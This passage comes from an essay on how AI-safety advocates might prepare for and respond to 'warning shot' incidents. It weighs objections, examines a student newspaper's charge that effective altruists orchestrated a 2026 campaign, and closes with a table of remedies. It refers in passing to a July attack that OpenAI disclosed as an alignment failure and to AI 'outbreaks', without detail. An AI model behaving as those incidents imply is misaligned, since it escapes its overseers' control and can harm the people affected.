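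Some people think advocates are already far above the right threshold. Another reader of Elmore's essay put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million and expected people to overreact to AI, just as they fear deaths from self-driving cars more than deaths from human drivers. On that view, a successful warning would do harm, because fear would delay a useful technology. Few advocates will accept the estimate, but limits that expire unless officials renew them would reduce the harm if they are wrong.

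### Warnings that advertise the technology

When governments are warned about what AI can do, they also learn what capabilities they could acquire. This objection has the best historical support. American officials responded to the first Soviet atomic test by developing a hydrogen bomb, and the NSA reportedly used Mythos after Anthropic had called it too dangerous to release.

Preparation can't remove this danger. An advocate who draws attention to an outbreak will reach generals as well as legislators, and can't choose which of them acts first. Security agencies may then take control of the issue, particularly if safety groups have explained the outbreak to them privately but not to the public.

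Advocates should talk freely about incidents that are already public, such as the July attack, because silence wouldn't help. But a group that has discovered an AI ability itself can still choose whether to reveal it, and should be slow to stage demonstrations of anything an army might want.

### The charge of orchestration

In October 2026, The Stanford Review, a Stanford University student newspaper, accused effective altruists of a premeditated effort to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the research on AI safety. The newspaper said the network had exploited the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation to gain influence.

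Many of the ties the article lists are on record or easy to check. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. Encode receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and so does Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated the July attack. All three investigators had worked for organisations in the movement or had other links to it. Anthropic was among the largest donors to the campaigns of both Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte. The article also mentions forum accounts, former flatmates and romantic partners, which show little more than that these people know each other.

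Its most specific evidence concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, but within 15 minutes three accounts had reposted the announcement, including those of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Coxon probably planned the announcement, and some people may have known it was coming. But people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first, and planning the publicity doesn't make his reasons false.

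The larger claim, that one network directed the whole sequence, is an inference from these ties and the order of events. The Stanford Review reports no message, payment or instruction connecting the letter, the investigation, the resignation and Dario Amodei's essay. It also prints no response from any of the people it names.

Several facts count against the claim. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, invited the investigators in and admitted an alignment failure. The supposed conspirators also disagreed about state laws, and much of the safety community criticised Amodei.

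The newspaper also describes Lieu's bill as drafted in direct response to the attack, but the published draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI's disclosure. The date undermines the newspaper's account, yet it could make the suspicion worse, because July 13 was also the last day of the period that OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate. Someone who already believed in a plot would ask how the sponsors knew. Most likely they didn't know and had been working on a general bill about AI shutdowns for some time.

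An early draft is the most useful thing advocates can have ready, but it can also look like evidence that they arranged the crisis. The playbook has the same problem. It tells organisations to decide beforehand which outside supporters to "activate", and to exploit their "first-mover advantage". These are ordinary campaign tactics that chip and oil companies also use, but the instructions would sound bad if someone read them aloud at a congressional hearing.

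Secrecy would make this worse when the documents came out. Advocates would be safer publishing dated plans before an incident, stating what they intend to request and what kind of event would lead them to request it. That would show they had wanted the same limits all along. They should also say who funds them and who helped with an announcement, which would leave critics such as David Sacks less to reveal.

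The public heard that METR and Redwood, which investigated the July attack, were independent experts. They were independent of OpenAI, but according to The Stanford Review, Redwood shares donors with a group that was campaigning for a slowdown. That doesn't show the findings were wrong, and much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own records. But a sceptical senator could fairly ask for at least one investigator with no ties to either side. The forecasting study has similar connections. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, paid for it, and Hedley helped with its data analysis and editing. The sceptics' answers are still informative, but an advocate who cites them should mention the funding.

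### Which objections count against preparing at all?

The table compares the objections by how much of the strategy each would rule out if it were correct.

| Objection | Does it count against preparing at all? | What advocates can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hoping for disaster is wrong | No, only against waiting and provoking | Report dangerous flaws at once |
| The event may never come, or may come too late | Partly, because time spent on a crisis plan may be wasted | Put work that is useful without an incident first |
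| A warning shot is a conclusion | No, it is a reason to prepare | Ask officials beforehand what would count |
| Repeated alarms cost credibility | No, only against preparing badly | Use levels of alarm and publish errors |
| Patched incidents breed normalisation | No, since it happens without advocates too | Keep one record that connects the incidents |
| A display of power increases demand | Partly, because advocates can't control who reacts | Avoid demonstrating abilities that armies want |
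| Security agencies take over the issue | No, only against relying on private briefings | Keep a public explanation and a civilian plan |
| Preparation looks like orchestration | Partly, because even honest preparation is visible | Publish plans, dates and funders |

Only the objection about demand for the technology could defeat the whole strategy. The others make it harder to carry out or show how to do it better. If drawing attention to outbreaks reliably increased support for a military buildup more than support for restraint, well-prepared advocates would do more harm than unprepared ones, because they would be better at drawing attention.

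The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether the strategy can backfire, since the outbreaks didn't visibly strengthen or weaken the Pentagon's buildup. Advocates can test their messages on the public but not on the few officials who will decide, so they should watch what those officials ask for after each briefing. If the officials mostly ask for access to the models, the briefings should stop until Congress or a civilian agency also attends.
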